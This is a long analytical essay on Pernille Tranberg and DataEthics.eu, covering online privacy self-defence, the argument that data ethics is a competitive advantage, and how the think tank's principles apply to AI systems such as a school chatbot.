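# Pernille Tranberg on data ethics as a framework for AI

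## From journalism to digital self-defence and DataEthics.eu

Pernille Tranberg is a Danish former journalist who advises companies and public bodies on data ethics and who co-founded the think tank DataEthics.eu in 2015. She and her colleagues use "data ethics" to mean responsible use of data that goes beyond legal compliance and puts people's interests before commercial and institutional ones. But her co-founder Gry Hasselbalch concluded in *Making sense of data ethics* (2019) that policymakers were using the term with "no shared definition". Tranberg starts from the demand that people should decide how others use the data about them. She and the think tank now apply it to artificial intelligence, which DataEthics.eu treats as a further stage of complex data processing that influences human decisions.

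Personal data is any information that someone can tie to an identifiable person, such as a name or a birthday, but also a search for symptoms or the places a phone has been. Profiling means combining such pieces to predict what a person wants, believes or suffers from, usually to sell them something, set them a price or screen them. Tranberg's early writing is mostly about tracking by default, where services record people's behaviour unless those people act to prevent it. The basic tool is the third-party cookie. When someone opens a web page, the browser also fetches code from advertising firms and social networks, and each firm can store a short identifying text, called a cookie, on that person's device. The browser sends the text back whenever it loads the same firm's code on another site. A firm with code on thousands of sites can therefore follow one browser across all of them.

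Tranberg came to data ethics from consumer and investigative reporting. According to her DataEthics.eu biography, she took a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University in 1995 and covered technology and investigations for the Danish daily Politiken from 1996 to 2005. She then edited Tænk, Denmark's counterpart to Consumer Reports, until 2009, and headed editorial development at the newspaper group Berlingske Media until 2013. After a research fellowship, during which she wrote about a trustmark for news, she was a special consultant to the Danish Business Authority in 2014 and 2015. Since then she has worked as an adviser, teacher and speaker. Her recent roles include a seat on the Danish government's expert group on big tech, according to MyData, a network that campaigns for people's control of their data.

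Her book titles show a change of mood. In the mid-1990s she published *Noget i Nettet* ("There's Something in the Web"), about the possibilities of the internet, and by 2009 she had published *De Overvågede* ("The Surveilled").

### *Fake It!* and its methods

Heuer and Tranberg's *Fake It* (2012) made Tranberg known internationally. Her co-author, Steffan Heuer, was a technology correspondent in San Francisco. The first English e-book came out in August 2012, and Heuer's own imprint published Heuer and Tranberg's *Fake It!* (2013) the following February. Between October 2012 and June 2013, the pair also wrote eleven columns for the Daily Dot, an American news site, detailing a method they called digital self-defence, in which individuals take steps to limit what others collect about them.

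In *They're watching you*, the journalists Heuer and Tranberg begin by listing what companies collect about people: their interests, religion, age, political beliefs, health, sexual orientation and friendships. They explain that much of this collection happens away from the sites people think they are using. A news page with an embedded Facebook or Twitter button reports the visit to that company even if the reader never clicks it. Google's code ran the search boxes on the sites of the US tax and postal services, so Google saw which forms people were looking for. Heuer and Tranberg say the average user encounters well over 100 trackers a day, but they give no source for the number.

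Heuer and Tranberg's *The true price of "free" online* estimates what all this is worth by dividing company revenue by number of users. As of spring 2012, the result was about $27 per person per year for Google and about $5 for Facebook. These are averages, and the columnists warn that no single sum can account for a chain of resale that users cannot see. Still, the sums are small enough to support their point that many people would rather pay.

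If a profile earns money because it describes a real person, the user can spoil it by lying, which breaks the link to that person. In *Why we all need fake IDs online*, Heuer and Tranberg tell readers to invent whatever a site demands, including name, birthday, age and address. They claim that data which nobody can easily trace to a real person "becomes meaningless". That goes too far, because an advertising network has little need of a name if it can recognise the same browser the next day. Two weeks later they partly withdrew the claim, writing that pseudonyms were not enough and that blocking trackers was "Level Two".

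By January 2013 the advice had settled into five steps. *Digital self-defense* (Heuer and Tranberg, 2013) tells readers to sign up with false details, never use one service to log in to another, install blockers and anonymising tools, withdraw permissions from apps when in doubt, and export their data and close the account at the slightest concern that they are being manipulated. Since 2017 Tranberg has kept an up-to-date list of tools in her DataEthics.eu guide, also called *Digital Self-defense*. The table lists the main measures from the columns and the guide, along with the gap each one leaves.

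| Measure | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| False name, birthday and email address | Employers, strangers and data brokers matching an account to a real person | Tracking of the browser or phone itself |
| No "log in with Facebook" | One company learning which other services a person uses | Matching by a shared email address or phone number |
| Tracker blocker (Ghostery, Disconnect, uBlock Origin) | Third-party cookies and social buttons | Whatever a site records about its own visitors |
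| VPN, a service that encrypts traffic and sends it through another server | Eavesdropping on public Wi-Fi; sites reading a person's location from the connection | Cookies and log-ins |
| Tor, an anonymising browser | Tracing by connection, cookies, browser or operating system | Anything the user types in or logs in to; it is also slow |
| Withdrawing app permissions | Access to contacts, location, photos and microphone | Data the user enters in the app |

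They had no faith in asking companies not to track people, and called Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends each website such a request, a stalling tactic by the advertising industry. The request was not binding, and almost every company ignored it.

### One person with two identities

Mette is an invented schoolteacher whose mother has Alzheimer's disease. The illness comes from a real conversation in DataEthics.eu's *Why Digital Selfdefense For Individuals is essential*, an unsigned book chapter from about 2018 that shares much of its wording with Tranberg's guide. In the conversation, a woman asks how Facebook can know about her mother's diagnosis, which she has never mentioned on the site. She had visited the Alzheimer's association's website.

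Mette keeps her real name for LinkedIn and joins Facebook as "Karen Holm", with an invented birthday and a separate email address. If she takes no other precautions, she might log in as Karen and then open the association's website in the same browser. Because the page contains Facebook's code, the browser sends Facebook the cookie from Karen's session, and Facebook can add dementia to Karen's profile. The false name does not prevent this tracking, but an employer who searches for Mette's name finds only LinkedIn, and a data broker (a firm that sells information about people, gathered mostly from other sources) that copies Karen's page gets a name that matches no other list.

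If she installs a blocker, her browser doesn't load Facebook's code on the association's page, so Facebook receives no cookie and no longer links the visit to Karen. If she also uses the Karen identity in a separate browser with a VPN, advertising networks can no longer match the two identities by cookies or by their shared home connection.

Device fingerprinting can still work despite all of this. A script reads the browser version, language, clock, type of computer and other settings, and the combination is often rare enough to single out one machine without a cookie. Separate browsers used to give separate fingerprints, but the 2018 chapter mentions methods in development that recognise one computer across several browsers. Web addresses can also reveal who someone is. At a Danish conference in late 2017, Marc Al-Hames, then head of the German browser company Cliqz, showed three addresses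 from browsing data that anyone could legally buy. One seemed to contain a username for a medical site and another an ID number from a bank. Al-Hames said that three to nine addresses are typically enough to identify someone. If Karen's browser opens Mette's staff page at the school even once, the two identities may be linked.

Friends can undo Mette's other precautions without meaning to. Karen's friend list is mostly teachers at one school. Her sister posts a birthday photo and writes "Mette" under it. A colleague lets a messaging app read her contacts, where Karen's phone number is listed under Mette's name. Mette can't prevent any of this through the settings on her own devices, and in *The illusion of privacy*, Heuer and Tranberg treat this as the basic flaw in every promise of privacy on social media. In *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, Munch and Mainz (2023) use the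 term "privacy dependencies" for cases in which one person's disclosure weakens another's ability to conceal information.

Tranberg concludes in her guide that readers should never put anything private on Facebook, even under a false name, because "much more is needed to hide effectively". An alias makes users harder for employers, former partners and identity thieves to find, but it mostly just adds noise to the data Facebook itself collects.

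The guide's warning that many apps listen to conversations through the microphone rests on much weaker evidence. The 2018 chapter cites a BBC report and anecdotes, such as one about a family who discussed a holiday in Dubai and saw adverts for Dubai hotels the same evening, and concludes that there are too many such stories to be coincidence. But so many people see so many adverts that chance alone would produce plenty of these stories. The Dubai adverts would also be explained if a relative had searched for the trip, through the ordinary tracking that the same chapter describes. Turning off an app's access to the microphone has little downside, whether or not the warning is true.

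### Objections, and how far Tranberg concedes them

False names break the rules of services that require real ones. In a 2013 reading at the SXSW festival, *Fake It! Your Guide to Digital Self Defense*, Tranberg and Heuer answered that people's identity and privacy matter more than such rules. The programme noted that Tranberg was on Facebook under a fake name. They responded to Mark Zuckerberg's view that anonymity is suspicious by arguing that Facebook profits from real names, and that whistleblowers and people who simply want to be left alone have honest reasons to hide. Tranberg's guide advises users never to take another person's name and to make sure that the people they chat with know who they are. This deals fairly well with the charge of dishonesty, but a platform can still close the account for breaking its rules, and the user then loses whatever they kept there. A reporter who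 tried living under an alias for Consumer Reports noted that doing so is legal as long as the alias isn't used for fraud.

The burden on individuals is a harder problem, and much of the evidence for it comes from Tranberg's own writing. In 2012 she and Heuer told readers that opting out of tracking applied to only one browser on one computer, so they would have to repeat it "again and again and again". Her guide also needs constant upkeep. It now recommends alternatives to ChatGPT, such as the Swiss model Apertus and the French Mistral, but still refers to Google Bard, a name that Google dropped in 2024. The reporter for Consumer Reports paid about $200 a year for encrypted storage and another $100 for a hard drive, and still could not hide whom she met or emailed. The Markup's *Overwhelmed by digital privacy* (2024) cites a survey in which just over 60 percent were unsure whether any step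 they took made a difference.

Protection may also make people careless. *The illusion of privacy* describes an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist at Carnegie Mellon University, who put the same questions, some very personal, to two groups. Those who believed their answers were anonymous or private revealed much more than those who knew the answers could become public. Heuer and Tranberg use this finding to criticise Snapchat and Facebook's privacy settings, but it applies equally to someone who feels safe behind an alias. They also quote Acquisti's complaint that talk of transparency and control serves to "push responsibility to the user" for problems others create, and then end the column by recommending encryption apps to users.

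A month later, after the first revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, Heuer and Tranberg (2013) wrote that the individual "doesn't stand the slightest chance of remaining private". That claim is hard to reconcile with a guidebook, unless the guidebook is meant as a stopgap while law and business catch up.

Tranberg agrees with her critics' last objection, that the skilled and the well-off benefit most. She and Hasselbalch wrote in DataEthics.eu's *Privacy Is For The Rich* (2016) that only an elite had both the knowledge and the money to protect itself. They expected this to change as it had with green technology, with demand growing, prices falling and standards following. In one respect it has, because Safari and Firefox now block trackers by default, which protects even people who have never heard of a cookie. But a company's decision did more to bring this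 about than users' own diligence or years of advice to them. In September 2017 Apple introduced tracking prevention in Safari, which had about 15 percent of the browser market, and within three months the advertising firm Criteo cut its earnings forecast by 22 percent, according to the 2018 chapter.

Tranberg's keynotes at the Danish conference listed by Boye & Co went from "Fake Your Online Identity" in 2012 to "Data ethics as a competitive advantage" in 2016 and "Data Democracy and Data Ethics" in 2022. In *Data Ethics*, Hasselbalch and Tranberg (2016) divide responsibility between regulators, businesses and individuals. In slides for the Danish engineers' association IDA, Tranberg asks governments to enforce competition law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. She asks companies to give users control and to practise Privacy by Design, which means building privacy protection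 into a product from the start. She asks individuals to learn digital self-defence and to demand better from governments and companies.

Tranberg concedes that self-defence is not enough on its own, but she still sees a role for individuals. Her 2021 book, introduced in DataEthics.eu's *A Data Democracy Comes With Individual Data Control*, describes a data democracy as a society in which people control their own data, rather than the state or business. Each person would still have work to do, but with better tools and legal backing. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, counts self-defence among six tactics against data collection and separates "defensive" from "productive" resistance. Tranberg has moved from blocking what she dislikes towards building alternatives, mostly through the think tank.

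### DataEthics.eu

The organisation dates from August 2015 and calls itself a "ThinkDoTank". Its founders were reacting to what they saw as invisible data processing, in which people did not know who used their data or with what consequences. Three of them still run it. Tranberg directs advocacy and communications. Hasselbalch, the academic director, holds a PhD in data ethics and sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020. The chair, Birgitte Kofod Olsen, is a lawyer with a PhD in data protection and biometrics.

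The fourth founder was Marianne Steen, who also wrote a guide to digital identity for teenagers with Tranberg. According to the think tank's own account, Catrine Søndergaard Byrne joined in 2017, when Steen left, and herself left in November 2019. A speaker biography, Privacy Conference 2018's *Pernille Tranberg* (2018), instead lists Byrne as the fourth founder, giving her name as Catrine Byrne Søndergaard.

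DataEthics.eu publishes a website and a newsletter, holds conferences, conducts research with affiliated scholars and takes part in European policy and standards work. It also offers a set of data ethics principles, a readiness test for organisations and a list of mainly European and open-source tools. It now presents the list under the heading of digital sovereignty, the ability to run one's digital life without depending on foreign technology companies. The founders stress that the company examples in its material are illustrations, not endorsements.

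DataEthics.eu is legally a voluntary association with a small budget. It refuses sponsorship from companies that it thinks handle data unethically, including Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, although Tranberg's guide recommends Apple's browser and watch on privacy grounds. Its funding statement lists an October 2018 development grant from the Open Society Foundations and a November 2019 grant from Luminate, an Omidyar Group organisation, for a white paper on how public bodies can buy AI ethically. It has also received a fee for work on the Digital Ethics Compass, which the Danish Industry Foundation funded, and a small fee for running a closed network of companies. The statement gives no amounts. The team works unpaid apart from limited fees on funded projects. Tranberg and Kofod Olsen also advise companies and authorities professionally on the same questions, which gives them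 practical knowledge of the field and a commercial interest in its growth.

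## The case against businesses built on tracking

In their 2016 book, subtitled *The New Competitive Advantage*, Hasselbalch and Tranberg argue that companies which handle personal data with restraint will beat companies which don't. In their account, people give "free" services personal data instead of money. The services collect it by default, so users feel they have lost control and stop trusting the collectors. People then install blockers, encrypt their traffic and give false details, which makes profiles less accurate and the adverts sold on them less valuable. Meanwhile, lawmakers tighten the rules. A company that never depended on tracking has little to lose from these changes, and it gains customers who leave its competitors.

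Hasselbalch and Tranberg criticise the surveillance business model, which means earning money by collecting personal data and using it to profile, target or influence people. They don't think anyone set out to build it. One of their sources is Ethan Zuckerman, who worked in the 1990s at Tripod.com, an early host of personal web pages. The company tried subscriptions and selling T-shirts, then settled on analysing users' pages to target adverts, because this was the easiest plan to sell to investors. Later, storage became so cheap that keeping data cost less than deleting it, and companies kept everything in case it proved useful. Erik Huizer, a Dutch internet pioneer, told Hasselbalch and Tranberg that "nothing went wrong intentionally". He said people had shared things with friends, and then somebody thought of combining them with other data.

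This history helps their case, since tracking won out because investors liked it and there are other ways to fund a website, but investors may continue to prefer tracking.

They also do not object to data as such. They praise Vestas, the Danish wind turbine maker, for using years of weather records to decide where to place turbines. They also cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that up to 70 percent of the value of internet-connected devices in 2025 would come from use between businesses, much of it without personal data. A firm could therefore give up profiling and still profit from data. They concede, however, that adding personal data can raise the value further, as when an employer monitors its workers' blood pressure.

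Much of their confidence comes from a comparison with environmentalism. Two decades earlier, they write, environmental reporting was new and many companies did not take it seriously. By 2016 investors demanded it, the law required it and a market had grown up around it. They expected data ethics to go the same way, "just much faster". They also warn, as in *Privacy Is For The Rich*, that privacy would at first be for the elite.

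Hasselbalch and Tranberg set no date, but "much faster" than two decades ought to mean well under twenty years, and ten have now passed. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people who stay, while someone who buys an electric car can drive it whatever the neighbours do. They list regulation, global standards and trusted certification among the things that brought industrial hazards under control, so that history supports the step about law better than the step about customers.

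### What people say and what they pay

Hasselbalch and Tranberg argue that tracking breeds distrust, relying heavily on Special Eurobarometer 431, a European Commission survey of 28,000 Europeans published in June 2015. They report that 71 percent accepted data collection as part of digital life, only 31 percent felt in control of their data, and 67 percent worried about a lack of control. The 31 percent figure looks like a slip, though the survey still shows that people were worried. In the Commission's summary, 31 percent is the share who felt they had no control at all, while 15 percent felt in complete control and half felt in partial control.

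People's answers depend a good deal on the question. In the Eurobarometer survey, four in ten were comfortable with companies using their online behaviour to tailor adverts and content. Approval was lower in a Danish survey that explained the tracking in more detail. Only 24 percent thought showing them personalised offers from the site they were visiting was a good use of cookies, and 10 percent approved of offers that followed them from other sites. The Danish figures are probably the better guide to what people think once they understand the practice, though people are more likely to say no when asked about adverts that follow them around.

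There is also evidence that people act on privacy concerns. In a British survey that Hasselbalch and Tranberg cite, up to 60 percent of users had deliberately entered false details about themselves. In another survey, covering eight European countries, one in three had lied online to protect their privacy. Two thirds of Americans aged 18 to 24 used ad blockers in autumn 2016. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the eight-country survey came from Symantec, which sold security software, and Hasselbalch and Tranberg acknowledge that people also use VPNs to reach film streaming services. More importantly, the forecast depends on people becoming another company's customers, and someone who invents a birthday to download a free report is still using the free service.

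Janice Tsai, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues asked people to buy batteries or sex toys through a specially built search engine. When the results listed only the shops, participants bought the cheapest product. When the results also showed clearly how well each shop protected privacy, they paid about 5 percent more on average to buy from the most protective ones. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) cites a European field study in which people also paid extra, and another in which buyers paid no premium when nothing drew their attention to privacy. The premium therefore depends on showing buyers how well shops protect privacy, which most shops have no reason to do.

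Hasselbalch and Tranberg misreport the second experiment. They write that shoppers could choose between an anonymous $10 gift card and a $12 card that tracked purchases, and that those told in advance about the better privacy protection were five times as likely to take the anonymous card. In the original study, Acquisti and colleagues recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, and their assistants described the cards to everyone in the same terms. They said that purchases on one card would be linked to the shopper's name and purchases on the other would not, and they avoided the words "privacy" and "tracked". The four main groups differed in which card a shopper held, or heard about, first.

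| How the shopper met the two cards | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the $10 card, then got an offer to swap | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the $12 card, then got an offer to swap | 9.7% |

The fivefold difference is between the top and bottom rows. Every shopper in the table was choosing between an anonymous $10 card and a named $12 card, so standard economic theory predicts that the same share would choose anonymity in each row. But about half of those who started with privacy refused to sell it for $2, and fewer than one in ten of those who started without it would pay $2 to get it. Confusion doesn't explain the result, because in a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7 percent took it. In the two middle rows, where only the order of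 description differed, the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The correct reading is worse for the forecast than the mistaken one. People who already live with tracking by default are in the position of the bottom row, so a company that sells them privacy is asking them to pay for something they don't feel they own. If awareness had made the difference, an ethical company could win customers by explaining itself. Acquisti and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and give more of it away. The cycle can also work in reverse, which is a good argument for legislators or browser makers to change the default. Still, the study covered one mall and a $2 difference, and the purchase data would go to researchers rather than advertisers.

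Hasselbalch and Tranberg also cite a survey that suggests people are resigned to data collection more than they are rebelling against it. In the 2015 survey, reported in *The Tradeoff Fallacy* by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 91 percent of 1,506 American internet users disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them "without my knowing". Hasselbalch and Tranberg summarize this as nine in ten rejecting the idea of paying for a digital service with data. Their summary leaves out "without my knowing", which probably matters a lot, because only 55 percent objected to a shop building a picture of them to improve its service.

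When the interviewers described a specific deal, supermarket discounts in return for data on grocery purchases, 43 percent accepted. Of those who accepted, 57 percent were resigned, meaning they did not want to lose control of their information but believed they already had. Only 32 percent believed in such trade-offs, even by the researchers' looser measure. People who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to be resigned and to accept. The forecast depends instead on people rebelling when they learn what is happening.

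Turow and colleagues, however, found no statistical link between being resigned and taking or refusing the discounts. Resignation was common, but they did not show that it makes people hand over their data. They also found that 65 percent did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission, which may be more awkward for an ethical company. If most people take the existence of a policy as a promise not to do this, a company gains little from keeping that promise.

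### The companies, ten years later

The book gives more than 50 examples of companies and organisations that were in some way ethical with data. Hasselbalch and Tranberg collected them from interviews, media reports and the companies' own websites. They neither compared nor endorsed the examples, and wrote that most were "still in a beta phase". This is a reasonable way to gather ideas, but it can't show that ethical companies do better than rivals that track, because Hasselbalch and Tranberg chose companies for how they handled data and did not compare the two groups' results.

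The American company SpiderOak was a promising case. It stored files that customers had encrypted on their own computers, so it could not read them. Its traffic grew by 150 percent after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013. The company has since turned to satellite security, where the new demand for its skills has come from a defence agency rather than a worried public. SpiderOak (2025) announced a contract in September 2025 with the US Space Development Agency for encryption on a military satellite network. It still sells the backup service. Hougen and Fox, in a Cloudwards review updated in August 2026, praise the service's encryption and clear privacy statement but find it slow, expensive and hard to recommend to everyone.

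Movvo is a stranger choice. The Portuguese company put antennas in shopping areas to pick up signals from passing phones, then sold retailers analysis of how people moved around. Hasselbalch and Tranberg included it because it said it anonymised the data and because it had obtained a European privacy seal. A few lines later, they warn that a phone's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth identifier can, with enough other data, reveal its owner. Even if the anonymisation was perfect, Movvo tracked shoppers by default, and they had to do something, such as switching off their phones' signals, to avoid being counted.

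Investors were keen at first. *Caixa Capital Risc leads €5.5m series A for Movvo* (Goria, 2016) described a platform meant to "understand, predict and influence shopper behaviour", and Tech.eu's *Shopper location data platform Movvo raises €5.5 million* mentioned a second privacy seal, from the American firm TRUSTe. Companies House's *Company Overview for MOVVO LIMITED (09859393)* lists the British company of that name as dissolved in December 2018, after insolvency proceedings. The two privacy seals did not prevent its failure, though start-ups fail for many reasons and its treatment of data may have had nothing to do with it.

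Advertising revenue kept growing. Google's rose from about $79 billion in 2016 to about $265 billion in 2024, and that of Facebook's owner, now called Meta, from about $27 billion to about $161 billion, according to the companies' annual reports. Not all of this depends on tracking, since a search engine can choose an advert from the search term alone. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that Hasselbalch and Tranberg mention for its growth after the Snowden leaks, makes its money that way and keeps no profiles of its users. In 2021 it said it was earning more than $100 million a year, or roughly 0.05% of Google's advertising revenue that year. Privacy can evidently sustain a business, but these figures don't support the forecast that it would beat the competition.

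Reviews of Hasselbalch and Tranberg's book were warm. A reviewer for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) liked its measured tone and hopefulness, and disclosed that it quotes the association's chief executive. The reviewer concluded that "getting it right is possible". The book's examples support that, but it is a much weaker claim than that data ethics is a competitive advantage. An analysis in the French journal Futuribles drew a more defensive lesson, that data is a risk as well as an asset and companies must take care if they want to be trusted. On its page for the book, Hasselbalch and Tranberg's think tank quotes Danish reviewers who called it a "must read" and "creepily relevant", though a publisher naturally picks the most favourable lines. The page also credits the book with changing data practices in many companies and governments, without naming any. It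 does quote Tim Clements, a privacy adviser who used the book in workshops on the GDPR.

### News publishers

Journalists have exposed a lot of commercial surveillance, but their employers also depend on it. Online newspapers were among the first to sell banner adverts, which promised to reach readers in a particular area. Google could then match those readers to their searches, and Facebook could match them to their real names and friends. Hasselbalch and Tranberg write that by 2016 those two companies took most of the revenue from cookie-based advertising, leaving publishers to compete for "the digital giants' leftovers".

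The trackers help explain why. An advertising firm with code on a newspaper's pages can recognise the same readers elsewhere and offer them to advertisers on a cheaper site. The newspaper paid for the journalism that attracted those readers, but the advertising firm keeps the information about who they are. Hasselbalch and Tranberg similarly argue that a company using the free version of Google Analytics, a tool for measuring website traffic, gives up control over its customers' data in exchange.

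Publishers can't rely on their reputation either. In the surveys that Hasselbalch and Tranberg cite, people trusted hospitals and banks most, and often ranked news media among the least trusted industries, alongside search engines and social media. The Danish publisher Aller damaged its own reputation through its gossip weekly *Se & Hør*, whose staff for years received texts about celebrities' card use from an IBM employee with access to payment card data. After the story came out in 2014, Aller lost readers and reportedly more than 4 million euros. The case shows that a privacy scandal can be expensive, but ordinary advertising trackers on a news site rarely cause as much outcry as this secret leak of card records did.

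A newspaper that drops its trackers has one advantage over a start-up, because many of its readers already pay. Suppose it has 1,000 subscribers who behave like the shoppers in Pittsburgh. If it keeps the trackers and charges a little extra for a subscription without them, about 100 will pay. If it removes the trackers for everyone and offers a small discount to readers who accept them, about 520 will turn the discount down. Newspaper readers may behave quite differently, but the example suggests that a publisher should make privacy part of the standard subscription rather than an extra. However, the publisher would lose the advertising revenue at once, while any gain in trust would come slowly, and a small publisher may not be able to wait.

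Before she wrote the book, Tranberg worked on a trustmark for news, a label that a publisher may display only if it meets set standards. The University of Southern Denmark (2024) lists her as its journalism fellow for 2013–2014, when she did this work. She and Hasselbalch later credited a similar tool, trusted certification, with helping to control industrial hazards. Others have since tried versions of the trustmark, with no stated connection to her. *The Trust Project launches transparency standards to help readers identify reliable news* describes a scheme in which more than 75 news organisations agreed on a common set of disclosures about their standards, working methods and journalists. At the University of Southern Denmark, the Digital Democracy Centre's *Trust and News Authenticity* project is developing a digital signature for articles and a label that marks their content as authentic.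 Both schemes address whether readers can believe an article, and a newspaper could qualify for either while advertising firms track its readers.

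## Five principles and what they ask of AI

In their 2016 book, Hasselbalch and Tranberg praised companies for being careful with data but gave them no clear standard to meet. The five principles from the think tank DataEthics.eu come closer to one. Its *Data Ethics Principles* takes European data protection and human rights law as the minimum, and adds that organisations should treat other people's information as they would want their own, or their children's, treated.

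The first principle, the human being at the centre, puts people's interests before those of companies and institutions, and gives the people the data describes the first claim on its benefits. Individual data control gives each person the main say in how others use their data and in what context. Transparency means people can understand what data processing is for, whose interests it serves and what risks it poses to them and to society. Accountability requires organisations to protect personal data in everything they do with it, and to answer for their subcontractors and partners. Equality requires special care for people whom profiling could expose to discrimination, for example because of their health or finances, and active work to reduce bias in self-learning algorithms.

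DataEthics.eu doesn't explain what to do when these principles conflict. A cancer registry becomes less useful as more patients withhold their records, so giving each patient complete control over their data could leave future patients worse off. The first principle doesn't resolve this conflict, because it only ranks human interests above commercial and institutional ones, and here there are human interests on both sides.

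The EU's AI policy uses similar language, and Hasselbalch worked on both. According to the European Commission's *Gry Hasselbalch* profile, she contributed to the ethics guidelines that the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019, and later led international outreach for the EU's "human-centric" approach. The think tank uses "human-centric" to describe technology that puts the affected person's benefit ahead of the company's or the state's and leaves that person the power to decide. In *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021), Hasselbalch concedes that policymakers agreed on little more than the special status of humans.

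Tranberg proposes asking whose interests a system's design serves. One of her examples is Predictim, an app that analysed babysitters' social media posts and gave parents a risk score. The sitters might have wanted to keep their posts private, or at least to read the report, but only the parents could see it. The technology did not require this restriction, so the developers could have shown the sitters their reports.

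### The questions on AI

DataEthics.eu turns the principles into a questionnaire for organisations. One question is whether an organisation that uses AI can explain "the criteria and parameters". DataEthics.eu's *FAQ* adds that the affected person must be able to understand the explanation, which must cover how the system reached a given decision, for instance on a credit rating or a social benefit. A bank with a simple scoring system can do this by telling a customer, for example, that a missed payment subtracts 40 points, a permanent job adds 20, and the bank refuses anyone below 100.

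The organisation must also consider whether people can influence the values, rules and input behind their profile. The bank's customer could reasonably correct a payment that the bank recorded wrongly, but a customer who could change the rules would decide that missed payments don't count. DataEthics.eu holds that an ethical profile always benefits the person it describes, which, read strictly, would rule out most fraud detection. The think tank's practical examples are milder, such as a patient adding a note to a doctor's record or an insurer letting customers comment on its conclusions about them.

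The think tank also asks whether the organisation predicts the behaviour of individuals or only finds patterns. It accepts individual predictions, such as those behind personalised medicine, if people can see and refuse them. It asks whether data is used to train an algorithm, but doesn't say what should follow if it is. It is firmer on addiction, warning that design that mainly serves to create dependence or increase sales may count as manipulation. Finally, it says the AI system should benefit the individual without causing physical, psychological, social or financial harm.

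DataEthics.eu's *Questionnaire for Data Ethics Impact Assessment* is a longer version that includes questions about lifelong monitoring, people's attachment to AI systems, job losses, environmental costs and effects on people who never use the system. The questions on attachment, jobs and the environment repeat the assessment list in the EU expert group's guidelines almost word for word.

The questionnaire can help an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes. But organisations answer it themselves, and it has no score or pass mark, so a company could fill it in and advertise its ethics without changing anything. The think tank recommends independent audits but acknowledges that few credible schemes exist. Even a certificate may not help much, since Movvo had a European privacy seal while it tracked shoppers by default. In DataEthics.eu's *How Should A Data Democracy React on Generative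 AI* (2023), Tranberg complained that Microsoft had passed as an ethical company and then helped start a race to release chatbots. The think tank replies that data ethics comes on top of the law and never replaces it.

### Individual control in practice

*DataEthics Principles to Safeguard The Autonomy of Humans*, from the think tank DataEthics.eu, argues that people should come before the cars and robots that tech companies call autonomous, and that control over their data helps people stay autonomous. The simplest way to give them that control is to process data on their own devices. If a phone recognises its owner's face without sending the picture anywhere, no company has a copy to misuse. The think tank's examples include Apple's assistant Siri, although Apple processed most spoken requests on its own servers until 2021.

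Tranberg described a more ambitious arrangement in DataEthics.eu's *If We Take On Personal AI Assistants, We Should Do It Right* (2024). An assistant that plans someone's days and monitors their health needs their calendar, email, bank records and medical history, and she would not trust the big technology companies with this data. She would use her rights under the GDPR to request copies of her data from her supermarket, her employer, LinkedIn and others, as she did with Facebook before deleting her account. She would then combine the copies in a personal data store that only she could open, and decide which sources the assistant may read. Each company would keep the data it already had, but only she would have the full collection.

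She named two Danish projects that seemed to meet her demands. Kin, a start-up then in pilot testing, was building an assistant that keeps data on the user's device and charges money instead of collecting data. It planned to use trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the server's operator can't read. The other project, the Data for Good Foundation, uses multi-party computation to share data. With this method, three neighbours can work out their average salary without revealing their own. Each splits her salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then announces the sum of the three numbers she holds. Adding these sums and dividing by three gives the average, and nobody learns what anyone else earns.

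These methods can keep companies out, but they don't determine whose data it is. Other people wrote much of what is in Tranberg's inbox, so when she gives an assistant access to it, she makes that choice for them too. Storing the data about someone's entire life in one place also makes it a better target for thieves than when it was scattered.

The think tank has also worked on a technical standard for such assistants. From 2017 to 2021 it held the vice chair of a project at the engineering association IEEE. The project aimed for an AI agent whose rules and values the individual sets, and which could negotiate with other services on that person's behalf.

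A society built this way would be the "data democracy" of Tranberg's 2021 book. In *Expert of the month*, Boye reports from a 2020 conversation with her that people could then use their own data to improve their health, finances and careers. To get there, they would need to understand data better and perhaps engage in some activism.

"Democracy" is an odd word for this, because citizens of a democracy make some decisions together, while in Tranberg's version each person decides alone. Suppose an insurer buys fully anonymous statistics showing that people in one district are ill more often, and raises everyone's premium there. The think tank accepts the sale of anonymous patterns, but residents who never shared any data would pay as much as those who did. Consent also means little when people can lose work by refusing it. Predictim asked babysitters for permission, but as Drew Harwell reported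 in the Washington Post in 2018, it told those who declined that the parent could not hire them until they completed the request. DataEthics.eu insists that people must be able to object without losing rights, but this would not protect the babysitters, because they had no right to the job.

The think tank can fairly reply that this is why it has a principle of equality, which covers discrimination and the power that data systems create. Individual control was therefore never meant to be the only safeguard. But an organisation applying the principles can judge for itself whether it treats vulnerable groups fairly, without giving those groups a say.

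### A school chatbot

An imaginary Danish school gives its pupils a general-purpose chatbot for homework. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The American supplier stores the chats in Ireland, and its contract forbids it to train on them. Noor, who is 14, uses the chatbot for an essay on the French Revolution.

| Question | The school's answer | Result |
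|---|---|---|
| Where are the data and the provider? | Ireland and the United States | Clear, but fails the think tank's preference for EU providers |
| Does the supplier train on pupils' data? | No | Clear, passes |
| Does processing happen on pupils' devices? | No, the model is too large | Clear, fails |
| Is the data on the server anonymous? | Codes replace names, but pupils write about themselves | Fails |
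| Can the school explain the criteria and parameters? | Not in a way that would help Noor | Does not fit |
| Can pupils influence their profile? | They can delete any notes the chatbot keeps about them | Fits only if it keeps notes |
| Does it predict individuals or patterns? | It predicts text | Does not fit |
| Does the design create addiction? | The school can't tell | Unclear |
| Do pupils benefit without harm? | It depends on how they use it | Unclear |

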